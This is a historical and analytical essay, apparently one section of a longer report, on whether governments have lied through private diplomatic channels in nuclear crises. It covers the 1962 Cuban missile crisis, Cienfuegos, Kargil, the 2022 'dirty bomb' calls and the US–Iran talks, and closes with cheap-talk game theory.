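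The journalists' remarks probably encouraged Khrushchev without being decisive. If they did, he was acting on a false belief about what Kennedy would accept in public, and Kennedy did not know that his own side had helped create that belief. This misunderstanding could have arisen without anyone lying, yet it would have done more harm than Gromyko's lie, and perhaps as much as the assurances in September.

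### Scali and Feklisov

On Friday 26 October, John Scali of ABC News had lunch at the Occidental Restaurant in Washington with Aleksandr Feklisov, the KGB's station chief, who used the name Fomin. Each man reported that the other had proposed a deal.

Scali told the State Department that Feklisov had looked haggard and had asked him what he thought of a possible settlement. The Soviet Union would dismantle its bases under UN supervision, Castro would promise never to accept offensive weapons, and the United States would promise not to invade. Feklisov's cable to Moscow, which Fursenko and Naftali found in the KGB's files, gives nearly the opposite account. Feklisov wrote that Scali was frightened, said American forces would attack within 48 hours, and then wondered aloud why Castro did not offer to remove the missiles in return for a guarantee against attack.

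Officials in Washington had only Scali's version. Rusk regarded it as the first concrete Soviet offer. Khrushchev's private letter, which arrived later that afternoon, was vague. He promised that ships bound for Cuba would carry no weapons and implied that Soviet military specialists could leave if the United States pledged not to invade. Kennedy's advisers read the letter together with Scali's report and concluded that they had an acceptable offer.

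That evening, on Rusk's instructions, Scali met Feklisov at the Statler Hotel and told him that the "highest authority" saw real possibilities in the proposal. Feklisov reported this to Moscow as a new American proposal, so Washington and Moscow each had a report that the other side had made the offer. A smaller discrepancy between the two men's accounts concerns Feklisov's suggestion that the United States withdraw its forces from the southern states. Scali said he avoided agreeing, but according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Soviet Intelligence Report on Meeting with Scali and American Proposal* (1962), he replied that the president could secretly pledge to withdraw them.

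Khrushchev knew nothing of this when he wrote his letters. Feklisov did not send his cable until about midnight, and it reached Moscow at 2:20 on Saturday afternoon, local time. KGB staff deciphered and summarised it, and it then sat in the KGB chairman's office for four hours. By the time the Foreign Ministry received a copy, Khrushchev had sent his second letter. Scali met Feklisov again on Saturday to protest about the demand to remove the Jupiters. Feklisov's report of that conversation reached the ministry an hour after Khrushchev had publicly accepted Kennedy's terms.

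Fursenko and Naftali doubt that historians will ever establish who proposed the deal. Feklisov is not a reliable witness, because he denied in his memoirs that he and Scali had discussed any settlement at lunch, and his own cable contradicts this. His family still maintains, in an account for the Russian International Affairs Council, that Scali brought the American terms. That account also gives different times for the meetings. Only Scali's word supports his version. Both men may have been roughly honest. The UN secretary-general, U Thant, had been suggesting a similar formula since 24 October, and two frightened people who already had the idea in mind could easily have disagreed afterwards about who mentioned it first.

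Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev was trying to deceive the other, but Kennedy was wrongly convinced that Feklisov spoke for Khrushchev. This mistake encouraged Washington to pursue terms close to those that Khrushchev eventually accepted in public, but it also made his demand for the Jupiters' removal look like the withdrawal of a detailed offer, when he had never made one. On the morning of the 27th, according to the notes in *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts*, Kennedy's advisers wondered which letter contained the real Soviet position. Some decided that Khrushchev had sent the first without his colleagues' approval and that the whole leadership supported the second.

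### The promise about the Jupiters

At 7:45 on the evening of 27 October, Robert Kennedy met Dobrynin alone at the Justice Department to deliver a message the president had just agreed with a small group of advisers. He warned that the United States would remove the missile bases if the Soviet Union did not, and asked for an answer the next day. In return he offered the pledge not to invade Cuba. When Dobrynin asked about Turkey, Kennedy privately assured him that the Jupiter missiles there would be removed.

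In his memoir, Robert Kennedy says he told Dobrynin that there could be no quid pro quo, but that the president had long wanted the missiles out of Turkey and they would be gone soon after the crisis. Dobrynin (1962), in *Dobrynin’s Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry*, recorded a more direct answer. By his account, Kennedy said the president saw no insurmountable difficulty if Turkey was the only obstacle to a settlement. The president would need four or five months to withdraw the missiles, Kennedy added, and could say nothing in public because an announcement would tear NATO apart. Kennedy put the assurance in his report to Rusk and then crossed it out.

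The American Interest calls this meeting the front channel because the president had planned it with his advisers and Dobrynin was the official ambassador. That label seems fair for the warning and the pledge. But the president and his advisers agreed to tell nobody outside the room about the Jupiters, and that part of the message bypassed nearly all of the State Department.

The assurance was true, and the United States removed the missiles from Turkey in the spring of 1963. But Robert Kennedy understated how many people knew about it. He told Dobrynin that only two or three people in Washington did, besides himself and his brother. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, later listed nine people who were at the meeting, in a passage reproduced by the National Security Archive at George Washington University. Robert Kennedy may have wanted to impress on Dobrynin how confidential the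 matter was.

Dobrynin reported Robert Kennedy as saying that some generals were "itching for a fight", but in Khrushchev's memoirs the remark became a fear that the army might overthrow the president. Rusk thought that Khrushchev had either misunderstood the remark or deliberately misused it.

#### Was it a trade?

The American Interest argues that the assurance about the Jupiter missiles was not quite a deal, because the Americans were going to withdraw them anyway and told Moscow so to remove a distraction. Rusk, who had suggested the assurance, remembered it in much the same way. He telephoned Robert Kennedy to stress that Kennedy should pass it on only as information, but by then Dobrynin was in the office and had already heard it.

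There is better evidence that the Jupiters were traded. Sorensen said that the diary passages he cut from Robert Kennedy's memoir were very explicit that the missiles were part of the deal. In Dobrynin's cable, the assurance about the Jupiters depends on Khrushchev accepting the rest of the settlement. Khrushchev then tried to confirm the arrangement in a private letter, which Robert Kennedy handed back on 30 October. *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin* (1962) reports that Kennedy confirmed an "understanding" but said that such a letter might surface one day and do irreparable harm to his political career. He would have had little to fear from a letter about a routine withdrawal.

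The president was also prepared to go further. He and Rusk arranged a fallback in which U Thant would publicly propose that both sides remove their missiles, but Khrushchev gave way before they needed it. The private assurance looks like a trade that the Americans worded so they could deny it.

#### Did it move Khrushchev?

Back channels probably did not mislead much after the missiles were found. According to The American Interest, Khrushchev had decided to give in, and had told his colleagues, before Dobrynin's report reached them. He feared an imminent American attack, and Robert Kennedy's warning gave him another reason to hurry. The timing casts doubt on the claim in the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022) that the exchange saved the world from nuclear war.

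That warning may have been sincere. On 29 October the president told two military commanders that he had decided on Saturday night to begin air strikes the following Tuesday. But the commanders had wanted to attack, and he had spent much of Saturday arguing for a trade.

The assurance still mattered to Khrushchev, who asked for written confirmation of it the same day. It made a decision he had already taken easier to accept. On 30 October he told the Czechoslovak leader, Antonín Novotný, that "mutual concession" had brought victory, which the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @60* (2022) interprets as an oblique reference to the missiles in Turkey.

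### What other people heard

Robert Kennedy had instructions to tell Dobrynin that any Soviet reference to the assurance would cancel it. Secrecy was therefore one of the terms, and each government had to mislead people on its own side to maintain that secrecy. The president began within hours of Khrushchev's announcement on 28 October by misleading his three living predecessors over the telephone.

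| Who heard it | What they heard about the missiles in Turkey | Who told them |
|---|---|---|
| Dwight Eisenhower | "We couldn't get into that deal." The only condition was a promise not to invade Cuba. | President Kennedy |
| Harry Truman | Washington had rejected the demand, and Moscow had gone back to its earlier proposal. | President Kennedy |
| Herbert Hoover | The Soviets had returned to a "more reasonable position". | President Kennedy |
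| Readers of the Saturday Evening Post | Khrushchev had "blinked", and Adlai Stevenson had wanted to trade away American bases. | Charles Bartlett and Stewart Alsop |
| Fidel Castro | Lippmann had given Moscow the idea of a trade. He heard nothing about the secret assurance. | Mikoyan |

Eisenhower had asked directly whether the Soviets had attached any other conditions, so Kennedy's answer to him was a lie. Bundy later defended what he and his colleagues had said as usually true "in the narrowest sense". He could do so because they had avoided calling the arrangement a deal. The Turkish government and the rest of NATO believed that Kennedy had refused to bargain with weapons on an ally's territory. When the order came to withdraw the Jupiters, his aides said the crisis had convinced him he did not want them there.

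Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, suffered personally. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) describes a memorandum of 17 October in which he urged the president to treat nuclear bases anywhere as negotiable. In the Post article, an unnamed official accused him of wanting "a Munich", meaning a surrender like the one to Hitler in 1938. The Archive reports that the president himself had written the Munich line into a draft. The marked page no longer exists, so the claim relies on letters by Stewart Alsop, Joseph's brother, and on interviews with his family. If Alsop was telling the truth, Kennedy attacked Stevenson for recommending much the same exchange that Kennedy himself had secretly made.

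The Soviet government similarly deceived Castro, who found the idea of a trade repugnant. Washington and Moscow had told each other the truth about the Jupiters, and each relied on the other to help deceive its allies.

The secret lasted until Bundy and Sorensen disclosed it in the late 1980s. Before then, it misled American officials who were trying to learn from the crisis. *Some Lessons from Cuba*, a Pentagon study, concluded that the "integrated use of national power" had forced the Soviets to back down. The National Security Archive attributes this conclusion to ignorance of the exchange. If The American Interest is right about the timing, the study was roughly right about why Khrushchev gave way, but its writers had no way of knowing what Kennedy had been willing to concede.

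## Have governments lied through private channels in other nuclear crises?

Governments have probably lied through private channels in other nuclear crises, but the evidence for every later case is weaker than the evidence for Khrushchev's assurances about Cuba. Five episodes have attracted suspicion: the American nuclear alert of October 1969, the Soviet submarine facility at Cienfuegos in Cuba in 1970, the Kargil conflict between India and Pakistan in 1999, Russia's telephone calls about a Ukrainian "dirty bomb" in 2022, and the American talks with Iran before the attacks of June 2025 and February 2026. Russia made its calls over official lines, and the American talks with Iran were public knowledge, so neither case involved a back channel in the strict sense. Cienfuegos is the closest to the 1962 missile crisis because it also concerned Cuba and the promises that had ended that crisis.

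### Cienfuegos, 1970

Kennedy and Khrushchev settled the Cuban missile crisis by letter and never signed an agreement. Kissinger's staff reread the letters in August 1970 and concluded, in a memorandum since published by the State Department, that the understanding was implicit and "never formally buttoned down". Kennedy had never formally pledged not to invade Cuba because Castro had refused to allow inspections.

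Moscow had just raised the subject itself. On 4 August Yuli Vorontsov, who was running the Soviet embassy in Dobrynin's absence, read Kissinger a note that complained about anti-Castro exiles and affirmed that the Soviet government still kept to the 1962 understanding and expected Washington to do the same. When Kissinger asked what had prompted this, Vorontsov mentioned press stories, including "many incorrect allegations about Soviet buildups in Cuba". *Soviet Military Buildup in Cuba and Crisis in Jordan*, a chapter of the official American documents, records the exchange. Three days later Kissinger delivered Nixon's reply that the United States would not use force to change Cuba's government, and that it took the Soviet assurance to mean no offensive weapons of any kind would go onto Cuban soil. He added that Nixon was holding back from extra reconnaissance flights.

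Kissinger later admitted that the note had made him and Nixon complacent. In a memoir passage that the State Department reproduces, he says they wondered whether it was a goodwill gesture before a summit. That same week the Coast Guard sent a cutter to escort a Soviet tanker, because the FBI had heard that exiles planned to sink it.

On 18 September Kissinger told Nixon that a U-2 had photographed a submarine tender, a ship that supplies and repairs submarines, beside four new buoys in Cienfuegos Bay. The photographs also showed nets across the approach, two barges, barracks and a soccer field. None of it had been there about four weeks earlier. A memorandum drafted in Kissinger's name on 22 September contained the complaint that the Soviets had "deliberately deceived us", though the editors of the documents found no sign that it reached Nixon.

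Kissinger's private view was more cautious. On 19 September he discussed the photographs with senior officials from the State Department, the Pentagon and the CIA. The State Department's U. Alexis Johnson pointed out that the negotiators in 1962 had concentrated on land-based missiles and bombers, and Kissinger agreed. Kissinger asked whether the Russians were violating an international understanding and answered, "Probably not." Six days later he told Dobrynin that he believed they were. According to his own record, but not Dobrynin's, he also accused Moscow of "maximum deception." He seems to have made the charge to the Soviets more strongly than he believed it.

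The August note came before most or all of the construction, so Vorontsov's remark about incorrect allegations may have been literally true on the day he made it. The assurance was also vague enough that Moscow could say a ship in a bay was not a weapon on Cuban soil. But if the Soviet leaders had already approved the facility and knew that Washington would object to it, the note was a misleading half-truth that would meet the test for deliberate deception. They probably had approved it, since the Soviet defence minister had spent eight days in Cuba the previous November and a submarine facility takes more than a fortnight to plan. However, unlike for 1962, there is no Soviet record here to show what the leaders knew on 4 August.

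Soviet leaders may also have expected Washington to notice the construction and put up with it, which would make the episode more a test than a deception. William Hyland, a Soviet specialist on Kissinger's staff, thought that Moscow was testing how much Washington would tolerate, and that it had asked about the 1962 understanding partly as insurance in case the test failed. Soviet crews put up the barracks and moored the tender in open view of aircraft that everyone knew flew over the island.

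Dobrynin brought Moscow's answer on 6 October, which said that the Soviet side "has not done and is not doing" anything at Cienfuegos to contradict the understanding. He added that Soviet submarines might visit Cuban ports but not "in an operational capacity". Hyland called this a partial and deliberately ambiguous retreat. He recalled that in September 1962 Moscow had said it had no need to send missiles abroad.

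Kissinger responded to the ambiguity on 9 October by handing Dobrynin a list of what the United States would regard as a breach. It covered storing nuclear weapons in Cuba, transferring them to or from ships there, building repair facilities ashore, stationing tenders that could service missile-carrying vessels, and building communications for submarines. When Dobrynin began to say that the Cuban situation was "not clear", Kissinger replied that both of them knew what was there. The tender sailed the next day. TASS denied any plan for a base, and the Pentagon announced that there probably wasn't one. In *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger told Nixon that they appeared to have resolved the matter without a public confrontation. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for 13 October, Johnson considered it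 a major gain that Moscow now accepted that the 1962 understanding covered missile submarines.

In May 1971 a tender and a submarine headed for Cuba again, and Kissinger protested. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for their meeting, Dobrynin explained that the Politburo monitored nuclear submarines but left conventional ships to the military, who were outraged by the limits he had accepted. He said he had not known about the voyage. This could also explain August 1970, if the diplomats wrote their note in good faith while the navy made other plans. But the excuse is convenient, and it fits the return of one tender better than the original project. *Confrontation Confidential* (2023), a study of the episode, finds that the talks that ended that month restricted the tenders too.

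Moscow gained a fresh American promise not to invade Cuba, and perhaps a few weeks of lighter surveillance. The channel survived, but it embarrassed William Rogers, the Secretary of State, more than anyone else. According to the State Department, he complained that he had "looked foolish" when he spoke to Dobrynin because nobody had told him about the talks on Cuba.

On the day Kissinger delivered his list, a more likely lie passed through the same channel. Dobrynin gave him a memorandum, meant for Nixon alone, about the ceasefire between Egypt and Israel. In it the Soviet leaders stated that there were not, and had not been, missile launchers with Soviet crews in the Suez Canal zone. Dobrynin stressed the point, and Kissinger suggested that the soldiers were wearing civilian clothes. Soviet veterans have since described serving with missile batteries near the canal, so the denial was almost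 certainly false, and the leaders who had sent the troops must have known it. But it concerned conventional air defences in a regional war, so it is better evidence of lying through back channels in general than of lying in nuclear crises.

### The American alert of October 1969

A year earlier Nixon and Kissinger had used their talks with Dobrynin to try to frighten the Soviet leaders into making North Vietnam settle the war. In May 1969 Nixon told Dobrynin that if Hanoi would not negotiate seriously, he could persuade Americans of the need for "other measures". In late September Dobrynin heard that the "train was leaving the station". In October Nixon and Kissinger ordered a secret low-level alert of nuclear and conventional forces. According to the National Security Archive (2007), they hoped to "jar" the Soviets into cooperating without alarming them.

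Nixon called the idea behind this his madman theory. In a 1972 conversation published by the National Security Archive (2023), Kissinger told a Pentagon official that the aim was to make the other side "think we might be 'crazy'" and might go much further. In *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, Sagan and Suri interpret the alert as a signal to Moscow and Hanoi that Nixon would do whatever was necessary to end the war. This is the usual interpretation and probably the right one, but the State Department's own historians, who had full access to the classified record, could not give a definitive explanation (Federation of American Scientists, *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery*, 2011). Some writers connect the alert with the 1969 fighting on the Soviet-Chinese border.

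If Vietnam was the reason for the alert, Nixon was at least partly bluffing. The forces really did change their readiness, so any falsehood lay in the threat the alert implied. Historians generally think that Nixon had shelved a planned November offensive against North Vietnam by early October, before the alert began. If so, the September warning may have been sincere, but the alert kept up a threat he no longer intended to carry out. He met Dobrynin on 20 October, during the alert, and told him that if Moscow would not help, the United States would "go its own way, using its own methods", which was vague enough to be true whatever he did next.

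Kissinger had also weakened the bluff in advance. Before Nixon joined the meeting in May, Kissinger told Dobrynin that Washington could accept any political system in South Vietnam provided there was "a fairly reasonable interval" after a settlement. Having privately signaled that it could accept a delayed defeat, Washington would have found it hard to convince Moscow that it might use nuclear weapons to win.

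Most of the people who carried out the alert sent a signal without knowing what it was supposed to mean. Even the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff received no briefing on its purpose. The alert had no visible effect. The Los Angeles Times' *Nixon Ordered Secret Nuclear Alert Amid Vietnam War* reports that Moscow showed no concern, and suggests that the Soviets may not have cared, may have had less influence over Hanoi than Nixon supposed, or may not have noticed. Dobrynin never mentioned the alert to Nixon's administration. After the October meeting, he concluded that Nixon was beginning to worry about sharing the fate of Lyndon Johnson, whose presidency the war had ruined.

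The secret lasted for decades. In *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy*, researchers at the National Security Archive explain that they asked for the Joint Chiefs' file in 1994 and did not get it until August 2002. The channel to Dobrynin was unharmed, perhaps because the Soviets did not feel deceived.

### Kargil, 1999

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The following February, Indian prime minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee rode a bus to Lahore, where he and Pakistani prime minister Nawaz Sharif signed a declaration intended to improve relations. During the same winter and spring, Pakistani troops crossed the line of control, the military boundary that divides Kashmir, and occupied heights above the Indian town of Kargil.

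After Lahore the two leaders also opened a back channel. Sharif's go-between was Niaz Naik, a retired diplomat, and Vajpayee's was R. K. Mishra, a veteran journalist who ran a think tank. ThePrint's *Book reveals secret talks and ‘Chenab Formula’ for J&K before Kargil war* describes their meetings in a Delhi hotel in the last week of March, where they discussed dividing Kashmir along the Chenab river. On 1 April Vajpayee met Naik himself and gave him a message for Sharif, asking for no shelling or infiltration while the talks went on. The infiltration had almost certainly begun by the time the message reached Sharif, who received it well, according to Frontline.

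Whether Sharif deceived Vajpayee depends on what his own army had told him. The witnesses disagree, and most of them have something to protect.

General Pervez Musharraf, the army chief who planned the operation and overthrew Sharif that October, maintained that he had briefed the prime minister before Vajpayee's visit and again on 17 May, 2 June and 22 June. According to Rediff, Sharif replied that one of the early briefings was about tourism and that another took place outdoors with tourists around, so nobody could have discussed anything secret. Sartaj Aziz, Sharif's foreign minister, attended the briefing on 5 February and also contradicted Musharraf. But Aziz served under Sharif, and Musharraf had good reason to want to share the blame for a defeat.

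Shahid Aziz, a general who had no obvious reason to protect Sharif, took a middle position, saying that Sharif knew something was going on but "was not fully in the picture". Musharraf called Aziz "an unbalanced personality", which the Foreign Policy Association finds odd because Musharraf had once trusted him to run the country's anti-corruption agency. Aziz's account is probably the closest to the truth. If it is right, Sharif knew of some military activity in Kashmir when he let the talks continue, but did not understand that his troops were seizing Indian positions.

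Indian forces discovered the intruders in early May but took a couple more weeks to realise they were soldiers, not militants. Vajpayee then telephoned Sharif and, according to a former Pakistani foreign minister quoted by Radhakrishna, told him, "you have treated me shabbily". Sharif answered that he did not know what Vajpayee was talking about and would ask Musharraf. This call seems likely to have taken place in the second half of May. If it did, and if Musharraf told the truth about the briefing on the 17th, Sharif was lying by then, even if he had been honest in April.

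Vajpayee's private secretary, Shakti Sinha, wrote that Vajpayee and Sharif spoke at least five times during the Kargil war and that Vajpayee came to believe Musharraf had deceived Sharif, according to Dawn's *Nawaz, Vajpayee spoke over phone in midst of Kargil war, says book*. India had also intercepted telephone calls between Musharraf and another general about the operation, which helped to show who was running it. However, Vajpayee had a political reason to take a generous view of Sharif, because he had staked his reputation on the Lahore summit and it would have been more embarrassing if Sharif had lied to him than if Sharif's own army had betrayed Sharif.

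Nothing suggests that Naik knew about the operation. He and Mishra kept working during the war, and Shamshad Ahmed Khan, then Pakistan's foreign secretary, has said that they reached a draft agreement on a phased withdrawal. In Kashmir Times' *Trump’s Boast Rekindles Kargil’s Buried Secret*, he blames a leak for its collapse. Sharif eventually agreed with President Bill Clinton on a withdrawal. According to the University of Texas' *India Update*, Vajpayee announced on 14 July that India had turned the intruders back.

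ThePrint attributes India's surprise at the attack mainly to intelligence failures, including a complete failure to detect the build-up of arms on the Pakistani side. The peace talks may also have made Indian leaders less suspicious. Pakistan's government was probably divided, at least until mid-May.

### The "dirty bomb" calls of October 2022

On 23 October 2022, the Russian defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, telephoned his American, British and French counterparts. He told them that Ukraine was preparing to use a dirty bomb, a conventional explosive packed with radioactive material, on its own territory. Although these were calls between ministries and the governments announced them within hours, the case is useful because Shoigu asked for the calls and made a specific factual claim to people who had to decide quickly whether to believe him.

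They did not believe him. In a joint statement that day, published by the UK government (2022), the three foreign ministers called the allegations "transparently false" and warned Russia not to use them as a pretext for escalation. Sébastien Lecornu, the French defence minister, told Shoigu that France refused any escalation, "especially nuclear", according to Euromaidan Press (2022). Ukraine invited inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who visited three sites and reported in early November that they had found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity.

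An inspection cannot prove that nobody in Kyiv ever discussed such a bomb, but Russia's evidence for its claim was poor. Slovenia's government pointed out that a photograph the Russian foreign ministry published was a 2010 image from Slovenia's radioactive waste agency, so someone in Moscow was either careless or fabricating evidence.

This was probably a lie, but the test requires evidence that the principal knew the claim was false. President Vladimir Putin may have ordered the calls knowing that the story was invented. Or Russian intelligence officers may have produced what they thought he wanted to hear, and he and Shoigu may have half believed it. No Russian record has come out that settles the matter. What Russia hoped to gain is equally unclear. If it wanted an excuse for escalation, Western ministers spoiled the plan by publicising the claim at once. If it wanted to make Western voters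 more afraid of nuclear war, it may have had a little success.

The episode did not close any channels of communication. DW reported on the Monday that the heads of the American and Russian armed forces had just held their first call about Ukraine since May. Both governments evidently thought a channel was worth keeping even when the other side had used it to say something false.

### The American talks with Iran

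The talks between Steve Witkoff, President Donald Trump's special envoy, and the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, are the most recent case in which a government has been accused of using private diplomacy to cover an attack. The two men met or exchanged messages through Omani mediators, but the talks had little of the secrecy of a back channel, since reporters knew the dates. Iran has no nuclear weapons, so the talks concerned a nuclear programme rather than a confrontation between two nuclear powers.

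#### June 2025

In early March 2025 Trump reportedly wrote to Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, giving him sixty days to reach a deal or face military strikes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes this as open coercion, and says Washington increased sanctions during the talks after promising to pause them. The negotiators held five rounds and scheduled another for Sunday 15 June in Oman, but Israel attacked Iran on Friday 13 June.

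Araghchi said a week later that Iran had come to see the talks as "a cover" for the attack, and he called American conduct "a betrayal to diplomacy" (The New Region, *US negotiations 'cover' for Israel's attack*, 2025). Trump said he had given Iran a chance to make a deal and it had not taken it. Both accounts can draw support from the facts, since the sixty days had run out but the next meeting was still scheduled.

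Israeli and American officials then supplied evidence for the Iranian version. According to *Official*, a report on the website Antiwar.com, a senior Israeli official told the Jerusalem Post that the Sunday round was "part of a coordinated US-Israeli deception" to lower Iran's guard. According to Israel Hayom's (2025) summary of a later Washington Post investigation into the planning, Trump and Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, used deception to mask the strike as the deadline was passing, and encouraged the impression that they disagreed.

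Officials who have just achieved surprise often exaggerate how cleverly they planned it. A source quoted in the same investigation described the thinking differently: "if talks fail, we are ready to go". Every government does that kind of contingency planning. The Wall Street Journal, in a report republished by To Vima, wrote that the negotiations "ended up being the perfect cover", which leaves open whether anyone designed them for that purpose.

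These accounts are easier to reconcile if we consider the last few days of the talks separately. Trump may well have wanted a deal in April and May. By the second week of June he had apparently backed an Israeli attack, yet shortly before it began he said he was still committed to a diplomatic solution. The Sunday meeting also stayed on the calendar, though by then it could only mislead Iran. If Trump knew by then that the attack was coming, as the reporting suggests, this meets the test for deliberate deception. It is unclear whether Witkoff knew. Israel gained tactical surprise, which helped it kill three of Iran's top generals along with leading nuclear scientists.

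#### February 2026

The two governments negotiated again the following winter. On 26 February 2026 Witkoff and Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, met Araghchi in Geneva for a third round of talks mediated by Oman. The Omani foreign minister, Badr Al Busaidi, said the talks had made substantial progress, and the negotiators agreed to continue the following week. The next day Trump said he was not happy with the way Iran was negotiating. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked, killing much of Iran's political and military leadership.

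American officials insist that they negotiated in good faith, but Araghchi says the United States attacked during negotiations. In a post quoted by The Media Line's *Iran’s Top Diplomat Denies Nuclear Pretext for Strikes, Cites Oman-Mediated Talks*, he wrote that Iran did not kill diplomacy and that "those who blew up the negotiating table did". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran strikes spark accusations of bad-faith diplomatic negotiations* (2026) reports that the talks had not been going well, which slightly supports the American account, though Al Busaidi, who was mediating them, seems to have been shocked.

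Another possibility is that the American negotiators were incompetent. Davenport (2026), in *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran*, argues that the team was not ready for serious bargaining. Negotiators who misunderstand an offer can sincerely report to their president that the other side is stalling. But poor preparation is also likely if the president did not much care whether the talks succeeded, so it does not show whether the talks were a sincere failure or a pretence.

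There is less evidence of deception in this case than in 2025. Trump complained about the talks in public the day before he attacked, which would be strange if he was trying to reassure Iran. No official is known to have boasted of a ruse, as the Israeli official did in 2025. But the two governments had agreed to meet again, and preparations for an attack on that scale must have been well advanced by then. The claim of deception seems unproven until more records or better witnesses appear.

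By late March, when Washington was pressing for talks in Islamabad, Iranian officials told the Pakistani, Egyptian and Turkish mediators that they suspected another trick. Axios' *Iran suspects Trump's peace talk push is another trick* (2026) reports that American troop movements had increased their suspicion, while Trump's advisers saw the same movements as proof that he was serious about negotiating from strength. Iran kept talking anyway, and in July an American official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Witkoff and Kushner had held productive meetings in Qatar. The same report covered Israeli plans against Iranian negotiators and a warning to Iran about those plans. Israel had earlier put Araghchi and Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of Iran's parliament, on a target list and temporarily removed them as talks approached, so they could be killed if they misjudged an assurance.

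### The cases compared

The two rounds with Iran have separate rows because the evidence for them differs.

| Case | Channel | Message | What the principal and messenger knew | What the sender gained | How it came out | What became of the channel | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert, 1969 | Back channel on the American side, plus a military alert | Help over Vietnam or we may escalate | Nixon had probably shelved the attack. Officers did not know the alert's purpose. | Nothing visible | Files released in 2002 | Carried on | Probably a bluff |
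| Cienfuegos, 1970 | Back channel on the American side | We keep to the 1962 understanding | Soviet leaders probably knew of the plan. Vorontsov may not have. | A renewed pledge not to invade Cuba | U-2 photographs | Carried on, with clearer terms | Unproven: half-truth, probe or divided government |
| Kargil, 1999 | Back channel and leaders' telephone calls | The peace talks are sincere; I know of no incursion | Witnesses dispute what Sharif knew. Naik probably knew nothing. | Little, beyond some Indian goodwill | Indian troops found the intruders; India intercepted calls | Produced a draft withdrawal, which collapsed | Probably a divided government; a later lie is possible |
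| "Dirty bomb", 2022 | Official calls | Ukraine is preparing a dirty bomb | Nobody outside Moscow knows what Putin and Shoigu believed | Nothing visible | Ministers rejected it; inspectors found nothing | Military contacts continued | Probably a lie; not a back channel |
| Iran, June 2025 | Publicly known talks through Oman | We will meet on Sunday | Trump apparently knew of the attack. Witkoff's knowledge is unclear. | Surprise | The attack, then officials' accounts | Talks resumed by early 2026 | Probably deception in the last days; a nuclear programme, not two nuclear powers |
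| Iran, February 2026 | Publicly known talks through Oman | We will meet next week | Unclear for both Trump and his envoys | Perhaps surprise | The attack prompted the accusation | Talks continued in July through other mediators | Unproven; a nuclear programme, not two nuclear powers |

A list of suspected lies like this one cannot show how often governments lie through private channels. Two of the episodes come from a single channel, Kissinger's talks with Dobrynin. To estimate the rate of lying even there, a historian would have to check everything else the two men told each other, including the many routine statements that were true.

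The count also depends on the standard of proof. If proof requires a record showing that the principal knew his message was false, the table contains no proven lies. If a lie only has to be probable, the table contains two or three, depending on whether Nixon's bluff counts, and only the bluff went through a back channel. The evidence is also uneven, because American files from 1969 and 1970 are largely open, whereas the Pakistani, Russian and Iranian governments have released very little, and the American records on Iran will probably stay closed for decades.

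## When does it pay to lie through a trusted channel?

The known cases are too few and too uneven to reveal a pattern by themselves. Game theorists have instead asked when a rational government would lie to someone who trusts it. Their basic answer is that it would lie when it expects to gain more from the lie than it loses in future trust. This has implications for when a lie is likely, and it suggests that a receiver may learn little from years of honest messages.

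### Why anyone believes a message that costs nothing

A private assurance is usually cheap talk, meaning a message that is as easy to send when it is false as when it is true. In the model in Sobel's *Cheap Talk* (2007), both sides' payoffs depend on the facts and on what the receiver does, not on the wording of the message. One alternative is a costly signal, an act or message that a deceiver would lose too much by imitating. Pulling an army back from a border is a costly signal because a government planning to invade would not want to give up the position. Another is verifiable information, which a sender can withhold but cannot falsify. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* notes that most theoretical work assumes either that a sender loses nothing by lying or that lying is impossible. Diplomacy usually falls somewhere in between, since a liar may need forged papers or an envoy willing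 to use them.

How much cheap talk can convey depends on how far the two sides' interests overlap. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), the sender can reveal everything and the receiver can believe it if both sides want exactly the same thing, but the receiver should ignore whatever the sender says if one side's gain is always the other's loss. A nuclear crisis falls between these two cases, because both governments want to avoid a war but each wants the other to give way.

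*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes that middle ground and finds that the sender in effect reports only which range the truth lies in. The standard textbook case shows why. Danger runs from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely. The receiver wants its response to match the danger, while the sender wants the response to be 0.1 lower. If the receiver took exact figures at face value, a sender who knew that the danger was 0.5 would report 0.4. The receiver would learn to add 0.1, the sender would understate by more, and exact figures would soon mean nothing.

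A vaguer report can still be credible. Suppose the sender can say only "below 0.7" or "above 0.7", and the receiver responds at the middle of the stated range, with 0.35 or 0.85. If the true danger is exactly 0.7, the sender would like a response of 0.6, which is equally far from both. It prefers the first message when the danger is lower and the second when the danger is higher, so it has no reason to lie about which side of 0.7 the truth is on. But if the sender wanted a response at least 0.25 below the true danger, no dividing line would work and the receiver would learn nothing. The general theorem still holds, although *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies mistakes in the original proof and replaces it.

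This helps explain why diplomats rely on elastic phrases such as "offensive weapons", but it does not explain how a lie succeeds. The receiver in this model knows exactly how the sender's interests differ from its own, so it discounts every message correctly. A rational receiver can be fooled, but only if it is unsure what kind of sender it is dealing with. In *Lying and Deception in Games*, Sobel defines lying by the accepted meaning of a message and deception by how the audience interprets it. He concludes that both can occur in equilibrium, where each side is doing the best it can given what the other does.

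### Building trust in order to spend it

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel 1985) introduced this uncertainty. The receiver does not know whether the sender is a friend, who shares its interests, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The sender reports repeatedly on matters that the receiver can check afterwards. A friend tells the truth, so an enemy who lied in the first message would be exposed and never listened to again. An enemy can therefore do better by behaving like a friend for a while, so that the receiver still believes him when he has more to gain from lying. Sobel calls the eventual lie cashing in on a reputation.

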